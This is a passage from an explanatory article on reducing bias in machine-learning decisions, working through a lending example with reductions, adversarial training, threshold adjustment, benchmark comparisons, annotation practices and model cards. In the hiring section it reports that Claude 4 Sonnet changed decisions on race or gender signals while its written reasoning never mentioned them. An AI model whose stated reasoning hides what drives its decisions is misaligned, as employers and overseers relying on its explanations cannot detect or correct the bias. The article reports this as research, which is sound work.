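3. Approving the south as well would add 40 mistakes, because the lender would approve 240 people who default instead of refusing 200 who repay. This becomes worthwhile for the learner when the discounts for the south's 320 members of group B exceed the charges for its 120 members of group A by more than 40. The charge must then be above 1/9 and the discount above 1/6.
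4. The learner now approves everyone. The gap is zero, so the price-setter lowers the charge, and the learner goes back to approving only the north.

The learner keeps switching between the two models, and the method returns a mixture of all its choices. Here, the lender would apply the north-only rule to a random third of applicants and approve everyone else. This mixture approves 93% of group A and 73% of group B, with an error rate of 46.7%, compared with 44% for the north-only rule alone and 48% for approving everyone.

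Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the result is nearly as accurate as the most accurate mixture available. The gap among new applicants may exceed the limit, but by an amount that shrinks as the groups get larger. For equalized odds, this amount depends on the number of people in each combination of group and label, and the lender's smallest combination is the 160 repayers in group B. The proof assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error in every round, which practical algorithms may do only approximately.

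The method can enforce demographic parity, equalized odds and several related measures, but not predictive parity or calibration, because the last two compare people who received a particular decision or score, and that group changes whenever the model does. If the lender asks for measures that contradict each other, the guarantees become meaningless.

The method's most awkward feature is its randomness, which means two people in the south with identical files could get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a lender that wants a single fixed model could try a grid of possible penalties for unfairness and pick the best result, with some loss of accuracy or fairness. This is practical with two groups, but with four, the grid for equalized odds has six dimensions and takes too long to search.

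### Training against an adversary

Neural networks allow another approach, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) describe in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. They train two models together, a *predictor* that estimates the outcome and an *adversary* that uses the predictor's output to guess the person's group. The adversary resembles the earlier test for proxies, but it runs throughout training and its results change the predictor.

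The adversary's inputs determine which fairness measure the predictor learns to satisfy:

- For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's score.
- For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true label, so the score helps only if it contains information about group that the label does not.
- For equality of opportunity, it receives the scores of people with a positive label only.

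At each step, training adjusts the predictor's internal weights in the direction opposite to this:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's error, and ∇ is the direction in which an error grows fastest. The term ∇L_P makes the predictions more accurate. The term proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A, and subtracting it keeps the predictor's update from reducing the adversary's error. The last term increases the adversary's error, with a strength set by α.

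In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which a hidden trait affected the outcome and was higher on average in group 1 than in group 0. The predictor received a noisy measurement of the trait, *u*, and the person's group, *r*. Ordinary training produced a score based on roughly 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*, which favoured group 1 both through the measurement and directly. Adversarial training produced 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6. The average measurement is one point higher in group 1, which adds 0.6 to that group's average score, and the −0.6*r* term cancels this difference. But two people with the same measurement get different predictions if they belong to different groups. If *u* is 1, the predicted probability of a positive outcome is 65% for someone in group 1 and 77% for someone in group 0.

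The researchers also used the method to predict who earned more than $50,000 in the UCI Adult census data, aiming for equalized odds. The ordinary model missed 44.9% of high-earning women and 36.7% of high-earning men. After adversarial training, the figures were 44.6% and 43.5%, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more men, a mild case of levelling down.

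In theory, the predictor satisfies the chosen measure if even the best possible adversary gains nothing from the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions behind their proofs do not hold for most neural networks. A weak adversary may also miss a remaining disparity. In their tests, the untuned method often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to increase α gradually during training. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". A lender that used it should therefore measure the finished model's error rates directly, on separate records, and not treat the adversary's failure as proof that no disparity remains.

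### Adjusting the decisions

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and the best-known post-processing method. To set up the adjustment, the lender needs past decisions, outcomes and group membership. After that, the lender needs only each new applicant's predicted decision and group.

The adjustment consists of four probabilities. For each group, the lender chooses the chance of a loan for people the model approves and the chance for people it refuses. The best values have the lowest expected cost while giving both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds them quickly.

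The lender's model has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but false positive rates of 30% in group A and 13.3% in group B. Suppose the lender leaves group A's decisions alone. In group B, let *k* be the share of approvals that it keeps and *q* the share of refusals that it reverses. To match group A, these must satisfy:

- True positive rate: 0.8*k* + 0.2*q* = 0.8
- False positive rate: 0.133*k* + 0.867*q* = 0.3

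The solution is *k* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2. The lender withdraws a random 5% of its approvals in group B and approves a random 20% of the people it had refused. On average, this happens:

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repaid | 128 | 128 |
| Approved, but defaulted | 32 | 72 |
| Refused, but had repaid | 32 | 32 |
| Refused, and had defaulted | 208 | 168 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
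| False positive rate | 13.3% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% |

Equalized odds now holds, but no more of group B's repayers get loans than before, since about six of them lose a loan and six others gain one. The only net change is 40 more loans to people who default, and a default can damage a borrower's credit record. Group A's accuracy stays at 76%. The adjustment uses no new information about anyone, so it cannot improve the decisions for group A and instead makes those for group B less accurate.

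This is the best solution if both kinds of mistake cost the same. But if a default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns, and each repaid loan counts as 1, the original decisions earn 416 − 3 × 104 = 104, while the adjusted decisions earn 416 − 3 × 144 = −16. The cheapest way to achieve equalized odds from these decisions is then to refuse everybody, which earns 0.

### Separate thresholds

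The lender can do better if it has the model's scores as well as its decisions. It can then achieve equality of opportunity without randomness by setting one threshold for each group so that the same share of repayers qualifies in each.

Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too. As the threshold for a group falls, its true and false positive rates both rise, and plotting one against the other gives an *ROC curve*. Two groups can have the same pair of rates where their curves cross, but those rates may suit nobody. The alternative is to use two thresholds for a group and decide at random for scores between them. For example, the lender might approve everyone in group B who scores above 700, refuse everyone below 650, and approve a random half of those in between. This lowers the accuracy of decisions about that group to match the accuracy for the group whose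 scores are least reliable.

Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost from 301,536 credit scores from 2003, part of the Federal Reserve data mentioned earlier. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default and compared its profit under several rules with the most it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each racial group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
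| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The figures are only illustrative because the label in these data is broad, covering a default on any account. An 18% chance of such a default corresponded to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan.

Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as partly an advantage. Without a fairness rule, a lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, because the harm from poor predictions falls on that group's members. Under equalized odds, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, and the lender can limit that loss by collecting better data. But it can also respond by lending less. Hardt and colleagues calculated that equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would repay them.

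### When adjustment misses a better model

Post-processing works well if the original scores are good. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is close to the best possible estimate from all the features and the person's group, the best way of adjusting it to satisfy equalized odds performs nearly as well as the best decision rule that satisfies equalized odds.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which adjusting a trained model's outputs fails completely. In one version, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, credit history matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The most accurate yes-or-no rule uses group membership alone. An adjustment of that rule can therefore use only group membership, and it can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone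 the same chance of a loan, which is no more accurate than tossing a coin. A rule based on credit history alone would have been 90% accurate and would have satisfied equalized odds without any adjustment.

A model that produces probabilities usually preserves some information from the credit history, which post-processing can then use. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure can happen with scores if the model can use only a few features. They recommend limiting disparity during training and then using separate data to correct what remains. They also prove that finding the most accurate yes-or-no model under equalized odds is computationally intractable in general, so practical training methods have to approximate it.

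A sample cannot confirm that two error rates are exactly equal. The lender's true positive rates of 80% come from 360 repayers in group A and 160 in group B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7.4 to 7.4 percentage points, so an adjustment that equalizes the rates in the old records may still leave a noticeable gap among new borrowers. The old records also include only people who received loans, so an adjustment based on them may not suit the wider pool of applicants.

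More basically, the adjustment ignores how a disparity arose. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the score combines a person's financial record with a feature that reveals only their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, it uses only income, which directly determines whether people repay but differs between the groups. Post-processing makes the same correction in both. In the first case it removes a kind of profiling, while in the second it compensates one group for having lower incomes. Some people would support both corrections, but for different reasons, and the statistics do not show which reason applies.

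### Using people's group membership

All of these methods require data on which group each person belongs to, at least during training. Lenders may not have this data, and EU law restricts the collection of some of it, such as ethnicity. Agarwal and colleagues describe training without it as an open problem. Hort and colleagues list methods that estimate the missing groups from other features, but the results then depend on how good the estimates are.

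Adding random errors to people's recorded groups can also protect their privacy, but equal error rates between the recorded groups then do not mean equal error rates between the real ones. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts Hardt and colleagues' method to this situation. It first trains a model that does not use the recorded group, which makes it possible to estimate the real groups' error rates, and then bases the adjustment on those estimates.

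Post-processing also uses group membership each time someone applies, which creates a legal risk. After the lender's adjustment, an applicant from group B whom the model refuses has a 20% chance of a loan, while someone from group A with an identical file has no chance. Kamiran and Calders rejected such rules in their own work because they thought it contradictory to use a sensitive attribute to make decisions independent of it. They also warned that an organisation could face complaints of reverse discrimination.

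In 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had more road accidents. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex or age, among other characteristics, in any part of a credit transaction. Neither example settles whether a court would accept separate thresholds for different groups if a lender had adopted them to reduce a disparity. But the lender would be relying on its good purpose to excuse the kind of explicit distinction these laws were written to prevent.

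Methods that use group membership only in training do not explicitly distinguish between groups when making decisions, but they can produce a similar effect through proxies. Suppose the lender adds income to its district model and trains it with a penalty of 0.2 for each approval in group A and a reward of 0.3 for each approval in group B. If income does not reveal a person's group within a district, these average out to a penalty of 0.13 in the north and a reward of 0.16 in the south. The model then approves people in the north if their chance of repaying is above 56%, and people in the south if it is above 42%. The finished model does not use group membership, but using it in training has produced different thresholds for the two districts. The lower threshold also misses some of the people it was meant for, since the 80 members of group B who live in the north face the higher one, while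 the 120 members of group A in the south benefit from the lower one.

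## What mitigation achieves in experiments and after deployment

Most of these methods reduced some disparity in their inventors' own experiments. Those results rarely help a lender choose between methods, because the researchers used different data and starting models and accepted different levels of remaining disparity. Larger studies have since compared many methods under the same conditions.

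### Separate thresholds against newer methods

After Hardt and colleagues introduced their post-processing method in 2016, hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested those claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They used four standard learning algorithms, alone and with five fairness methods that change the data or the training, for a total of 20 combinations. They trained 50 versions of each on five large sets of US census survey data, for tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, and compared error rates across four racial groups. Including further tests, the study covered 11,000 models.

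Earlier comparisons of post-processing with other methods were often unfair. Some required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal across groups but let the other method leave a gap. Others gave the other method a better model to start from. Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem by letting post-processing leave a gap of any chosen size. For the second, they used *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its thresholds to maximize accuracy, whatever the gap.

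Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a 15-point gap in error rates, and model B is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 81%, A's scores are probably more informative, and adjusting A's thresholds to narrow its gap to 5 points should still leave it more accurate than B.

On every data set, Cruz and Hardt adjusted the thresholds of the most accurate model, and the results matched or beat all the others at every gap size, allowing for sampling error. Zemel and colleagues' representations could achieve small gaps, but the resulting models were much less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues' game-based method did much better, though it took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

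The other methods still have uses. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method. Its advantage came from better scores, perhaps because such methods use more computing power. The study covered only tables of records, for which ordinary algorithms may already produce scores close to the best possible. That would explain why failures like the one Woodworth and colleagues constructed did not appear. A lender that cannot legally use separate thresholds for different groups will have to use another method, even if it is less accurate.

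Making error rates exactly equal across groups may require some random decisions, as described earlier. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a 5-point gap between groups' error rates made randomness unnecessary.

### Image models and the value of ordinary tuning

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven image data sets, with tasks ranging from recognising wavy hair to judging whether a skin lesion was malignant. Most fairness methods did not reliably beat ordinary training with carefully chosen settings, and none was best on every data set. Two ordinary training choices consistently affected both accuracy and disparities: whether training started from an existing model, and which procedure updated the model's weights.

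They also checked whether each method made any group worse off. Their standard, *fairness without harm*, requires every group's average error to be no higher than under ordinary training:

error(new model | group) ≤ error(ordinary model | group), for every group

Adding up their test results gives the following counts, where each case is one method on one data set:

| Accuracy compared with ordinary training | RandAugment | The 12 other methods |
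|---|---|---|
| Better for both groups | 7 | 22 |
| Better only for the group with lower accuracy | 0 | 9 |
| Better only for the group with higher accuracy | 0 | 13 |
| Worse for both groups | 0 | 39 |

RandAugment randomly distorts training images, for example by rotating them, so that the model learns from more varied examples. Although it is not a fairness method, Tan and colleagues recommend trying it first, which seems sensible. But their claim that it consistently reduces disparities is too strong. The accuracy gap between groups widened slightly on five of the seven data sets because the group that was already ahead improved more.

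In tests of large models that answer questions about images, larger versions were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. Between the smallest and largest versions of LLaVA, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, while the average gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Switching to a different model family made more difference than switching to a larger model.

### Rankings that change with the data

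With FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular data sets, researchers can test how much a method's success depends on the data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) combined these data sets with different sensitive attributes to create 136 test cases. They ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary model on each case five times, training 5,440 models in all.

Many of the interventions changed a measure of accuracy or disparity by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learned representations, adversarial training and a grid search based on Agarwal and colleagues' method tended to rank well, but their rankings varied widely and no method was consistently best. Learned representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

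How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute was one of the main influences on every method's results. The proxy test described earlier may therefore help a lender judge whether a method is likely to work on its records, though the lender would still have to try several methods. Nearly 60% of the data sets come from the United States, so the results are less informative about other countries.

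Simson and colleagues' results are compatible with Cruz and Hardt's because FairGround used separate thresholds to adjust a simple logistic regression model, whereas Cruz and Hardt adjusted the most accurate model they could find.

### Language models as predictors

Some researchers have tried using language models for the same predictions. They turn each record into a sentence and put a few labelled examples in the prompt, chosen to encourage fair answers. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of this approach with eight traditional mitigation methods on the Adult census data, COMPAS and a set of credit records.

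Traditional methods left a gap in positive predictions that was 48% smaller on average than the gap left by mitigation with GPT-4o-mini, and their accuracy was 11% higher. The difference was largest for race in the COMPAS data, where the average gap after mitigation was 39 percentage points with the language model and 12 with traditional methods.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with GPT-5 and three other advanced models, and traditional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5's release in 2025, so the size of the difference may have changed.

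Earlier studies had reported more promising results partly because they tested language models on artificially balanced data, with equal numbers from each group and of each outcome. When Li and colleagues used test sets with natural proportions instead, the average gap between groups in positive predictions more than doubled. Training the language model on all the records, instead of showing it 16 examples, made it competitive with traditional methods but not significantly fairer.

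These experiments give a lender with a table of records little reason to use a language model. Employers have more reason to use one, because much of what they need to assess is written text.

### Hiring prompts and internal edits

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of applications that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as names. In simple tests, instructions to avoid discrimination kept the difference in interview rates close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

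The instructions stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and its public description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences between groups then reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's rose from 2 points to 11. Wherever differences appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases do not seem to be the main cause.

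Swapping the names on the résumés exposed a problem that the models' written reasoning did not reveal. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for text about each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling, to find a direction *u* associated with race. They then changed each activation *v* as follows:

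v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along the direction *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 4 and 2, every activation moves to 3 along *u* and does not otherwise change.

In the four open models, the edit usually reduced the difference in interview rates to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni group, although the researchers had found the direction using other signals. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

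An employer needs access to a model's internals to make this edit, so it cannot edit a model it uses only through another company's service. The experiments covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The edit also removes only the effect of a candidate's perceived group, so it does not correct for experience the candidate lacks because earlier employers discriminated.

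### When groups should get different answers

In some situations, ignoring group differences is a mistake. US employment law may require a shop to let an employee wear a hijab despite a rule against headwear, but it doesn't require the same for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike.

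A set of 16,000 questions tests whether models can recognise when a difference between groups matters. Half the questions require the model to distinguish between groups, and half require it to treat them the same. One score is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. A second score falls when the model draws distinctions it shouldn't, so a model cannot do well on both by always treating groups differently.

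Wang and colleagues studied ten models and found that existing ways of reducing bias could backfire. For example, prompting a model to avoid bias could make it deny a factual difference between groups. Some of their questions depend on values, such as whether an occupation should make more effort to recruit a particular group, and a low score on those may only show that the model does not share the researchers' values. Low scores on the factual and legal questions are harder to explain this way.

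Karvonen and Marks's edit might have the same side effect. They applied it to every word and every layer of the model, and they tested the edited model on general knowledge and hiring decisions but not on questions like these. An employer could limit the risk by using the edited model only to screen candidates and a different one for legal advice.

### When a better score leaves people worse off

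*Levelling down* means reducing a disparity by making one group worse off without helping anyone else. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common fairness measures encourage this because they depend only on the gap between groups.

Tan and colleagues tested skin lesion models by measuring how often each ranked a malignant lesion above a harmless one. With ordinary training, the model did so about 89% of the time for one age group and 85% for the other. A method called MCDP made the two groups' error rates almost equal, as equalized odds requires, but lowered those figures to about 83% and 80%. A clinic that looked only at equalized odds would choose the MCDP model, although it is worse at distinguishing malignant from harmless lesions in both groups.

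In medical diagnosis, nobody benefits when the model becomes less accurate for one group. In lending, someone else may benefit if the lender has a fixed amount of money, because a loan refused to someone in group A can then go to someone in group B.

Mitigation can also harm a subgroup that nobody checked. Suppose the lender raises group B's approvals from 160 to 240 to match group A's 60% approval rate. Half of group B are women, and the original model approved 80 women and 80 men. If the new model gives more weight to unbroken employment, it might approve 180 men and only 60 women. The lender would achieve demographic parity between groups A and B but approve fewer women from group B than before.

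Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, argue that some blind spots will always remain, because organisations can correct only the biases they anticipate or discover. They quote a technology worker on how such problems are discovered: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

### What happens after the loan

A decision that looks fair today may harm people later. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their credit example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected change is:

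75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. A lender with the earlier break-even point of 75% therefore refuses some people whose scores would probably rise if they got a loan. A fairness rule that makes the lender approve those people helps them, but one that pushes approvals much further can lower a group's average score.

The running example shows how this can happen:

| Rule for group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Total change in credit scores |
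|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 128 | 32 | +4,800 |
| Equalized odds, with the earlier adjustment | 128 | 72 | −1,200 |
| Demographic parity, at best | 160 | 80 | 0 |

To achieve demographic parity, the lender must approve 80 more people in group B. Even if these include all 32 repayers it previously refused, the other 48 will default, and their losses cancel the group's entire gain. If the 80 include fewer repayers, the group's average score falls.

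Liu, Dean and colleagues found that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise or lower a group's credit scores, depending on the circumstances. These rules have more room to help when the lender underestimates how often a group repays. The model covers only one round of lending and measures only credit scores. A loan may be valuable for other reasons, such as paying for training, and a default may do more damage than the drop in score reflects.

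### Fair parts, unfair whole

People often face several decisions in a row, and each can pass a fairness test while the combination fails. Suppose the lender uses two models, one for credit risk and one for fraud, and grants a loan only if both approve. Each model approves 80% of repayers in each group. In group A, both models refuse the same 72 repayers, so 288 of the 360 (80%) get loans. In group B, each model refuses 32 repayers whom the other approves, so only 96 of the 160 (60%) get loans.

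If one approval were enough, as when people can apply to two lenders, the advantage would reverse. Group A's rate would still be 80%, but every repayer in group B would get a loan. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed that systems that are fair separately can be unfair together. An organisation can avoid the problem within its own process by testing the final decision as well as each step, but a lender can't easily test how its decisions combine with its competitors' decisions.

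Some unequal burdens are visible only across employers. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, notes that companies mostly use automated video interviews and personality games for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call centre work. Even if each tool treats its applicants equally, the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on people with lower incomes.

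### Minimum standards

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose requiring minimum standards instead of equality. For example, a clinic could require its model to detect at least 90% of malignant lesions in each age group. Levelling down, which means making the model worse for the group it serves better, would not help the clinic meet that standard.

Setting a minimum standard for one kind of error can still increase another. The model could detect more cancers by flagging more lesions, which would send more healthy people for biopsies. The clinic could limit false alarms too, but it might then need better data to meet both standards. Minimum standards also allow a gap between groups to remain, as RandAugment's results show. That gap is easier to accept when helping one group takes nothing from the other than when the groups compete for the same loans.

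### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many models can be equally accurate on the same data. The lender's model makes 208 mistakes on 1,000 people. A second model could also make 208 mistakes, but on entirely different people. The two would then disagree about 416 applicants. One might have a much smaller approval gap than the other, and choosing it would not reduce accuracy.

US employment discrimination law gives organisations a reason to look for such models. An employer that can justify a practice may still lose a case if an alternative would have served the same purpose with less disparity. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) describes a program that searches for these models automatically. It varies the settings of a *random forest*, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and switches the recorded group of some people in the training data. It then offers the user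 a range of models, from the most accurate to the one with the least disparity. Across 11 tasks, the program substantially reduced disparities while keeping accuracy about the same.

Searching many models risks picking one that looks fair only by chance. Tan and colleagues selected models using one set of images and checked them on another. Except with RandAugment, the chosen model's effect on the two groups fell into the same category on both sets in only about half the cases. A lender should therefore set aside some records for a final check.

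Individual decisions are also harder to defend when several models are equally accurate. If one model approves an applicant and another refuses them, the applicant may lose a loan because of a random setting in training. A smaller gap is a reason to choose one model over another, but it doesn't explain to the applicant why they in particular were refused. The lender could send a loan officer the cases on which its best models disagree, but this would bring back the officer's errors and prejudices.

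### How much accuracy mitigation costs

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the average cost of traditional mitigation was small:

| Data and sensitive attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap in positive predictions before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 84.9% | 83.4% | 18.1 points | 10.8 points |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.6% | 64.4% | 28.4 points | 12.7 points |
| Credit, sex | 81.3% | 81.0% | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

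Averages hide large differences between methods. On the Adult data, adversarial training cut the gap between men and women in positive predictions to 4.8 points but raised the gap in true positive rates from 9.6 to 21.8 points. On the COMPAS data, it increased both gaps.

Correlation Tuning, introduced in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025), produced one of the better results. It changes the recorded group of some people in the training data until group and outcome are unrelated. The lender would relabel 100 of group A's repayers as group B, so that 260 of 500 people in each group had repaid. A second step adjusts the number of people relabelled to allow for proxies.

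In tests on ten tasks, Xiao and colleagues' method cut three measures of disparity by 47% to 58% on average, without a large loss of accuracy. It was less effective for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, where it reduced the true positive gap by 30% instead of 51%. Li and colleagues also found that the method performed well, but the two teams share two researchers, so this is not independent confirmation.

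These figures may understate the lender's loss because a default costs more than a missed customer. If the labels are biased, the figures may instead overstate the loss.

### After deployment

All these comparisons used stored data or test prompts, so they did not change who got a loan or a job. The test of the corrected health software, described earlier, also used only existing records.

Narayanan, a co-author of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues that the movement for fair algorithms has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He finds few cases in which treating a problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. The better examples include Facebook's system for reducing disparities in who sees certain advertisements, and changes to a British police tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Amazon stopped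 using a résumé screener instead of repairing it after discovering that it was biased against women.

These cases show that organisations sometimes act, usually under public or legal pressure. They are too few and too different to show how often mitigation improves people's lives. Narayanan's overall judgement is also hard to test, since nobody can count the harmful systems that companies abandoned early for fear of criticism.

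A more basic problem in his hiring examples is that a tool can pass a test for bias without working well. One interview tool gave the same performance a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the candidate's video, and removing disparities from such a tool would not make it useful.

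## Documenting data and models and explaining decisions

Every mitigation method described so far relies on recorded labels or groups, and most rely on both. How reliable those records are depends on how people produced them, which is hard to find out afterwards. Some of the work of accounting for bias therefore comes before data collection.

### Planning the collection

Suppose the lender wants to use applicants' bank statements and pays people (*annotators*) to sort the payments into categories such as rent, savings and debt. The lender should record whose statements it has and whose it lacks. People who mostly use cash will have short statements, and if many of them belong to group B, the data will describe that group less well.

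The documentation should also record how the annotators were chosen, because people may misread habits they don't share. In hate speech data, for example, annotators tend to label African American English as offensive. Harris and colleagues (2022) found that in Twitter data this happened because speakers of African American English use swear words differently.

Annotators' disagreements are also worth keeping. Suppose three of five annotators label a monthly transfer to a relative abroad as a debt, and two label it as a gift. The usual practice is to keep only the majority's label, so the data would look as if all five had agreed. If the two who disagreed were the only ones who had sent such transfers themselves, the lender would lose its best evidence of a mistake. Some researchers now train models on all the labels for this reason.

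However, Ntoutsi and colleagues point out that in subjective tasks, annotators can agree completely on a biased label. If the lender's instructions define every regular transfer to a person as a debt, all five annotators will label these transfers "debt", and group B may look more indebted than it is. The lender could ask experts in advance where such problems might arise, but the survey cites research in which even high-quality assessors gave biased answers.

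### Annotators or instructions?

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that much research on paid annotation overestimates how much freedom annotators have. This research treats the workers' own opinions as a main source of biased labels and looks for ways to detect or restrain them. But clients decide what counts as a correct answer, and workers who depend on the income have little choice but to comply. The Argentine workers the researchers interviewed earned about $1.80 an hour.

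*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides the best measurements of how instructions affect the questions that paid workers write. It covers 14 sets of questions that test how well models understand language. Workers wrote the questions after reading a few examples from the researchers in charge. On average, 73% of the examples in a set shared one pattern of words, and about 60% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern. In one set about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

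The workers might have chosen these words anyway, so Parmar and colleagues also compared questions from workers who had seen no examples. The pattern was much less common in both sets they tested, which is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the repetition. The repetition also affected the models' scores. After training on all the questions, smaller models scored an average of 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For larger models, the gap was only 1.4 points.

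These results concern wording, so they do not show that instructions create bias against social groups. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) addresses that question more directly. It draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, mainly about work outsourced to Venezuela and Argentina. One task told workers to label the race of people in photographs as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or "Ambiguous". Many of the Latin American workers found these categories meaningless because they came from a US company's idea of race. A worker on another task explained that the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark any other answer wrong. Some instructions also threatened to ban workers or withhold their pay.

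*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) similarly concludes from fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia that clients' priorities shape labels far more than research on annotators' opinions suggests. But interviews and observation cannot measure how many labels would have changed under different instructions, or rule out bias among annotators. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* itself cites a 2019 experiment whose authors argued that workers with extreme opinions can distort labels.

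The lender could separate the two effects by giving the same statements to several teams. Comparing teams with the same instructions would show whether the choice of annotators matters, and comparing similar teams with different instructions would show whether the instructions matter. A less common approach is to let annotators help write the categories. Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, took this approach in a series of workshops where journalists and activists discussed news stories about gender-related violence. Discussion can reveal a bad category before anyone uses it thousands of times, but it is slow and would be expensive for large data sets.

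### Datasheets and model cards

Instructions and sampling decisions help later users only if someone writes them down. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set should have a *datasheet*, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why someone created the data, what they contain, how people collected and labelled them, what uses are suitable, and who maintains them. It is also the natural place to explain how the creators handled missing values. For example, if the lender replaced missing incomes with the average, later users need to know that those incomes are guesses.

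A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, does the same job for a trained model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints their list of suggested contents. An extract from the lender's card might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding whether to approve personal loans |
| Out-of-scope use | Setting interest rates |
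| Decision threshold | Approve if the estimated chance of repayment is at least 75% |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 past borrowers, 600 in group A and 400 in group B; nobody whom loan officers refused |
| Results by group | Approval rate: 60% in A, 40% in B. True positive rate: 80% in both. False positive rate: 30% in A, 13.3% in B |
| Results for combined groups | 8 of 20 women over 60 in group B approved, too few for a reliable comparison |
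| Ethical considerations | District may act as a proxy for group |
| Caveats and recommendations | One branch may report late payments more strictly than others; check its records before retraining |

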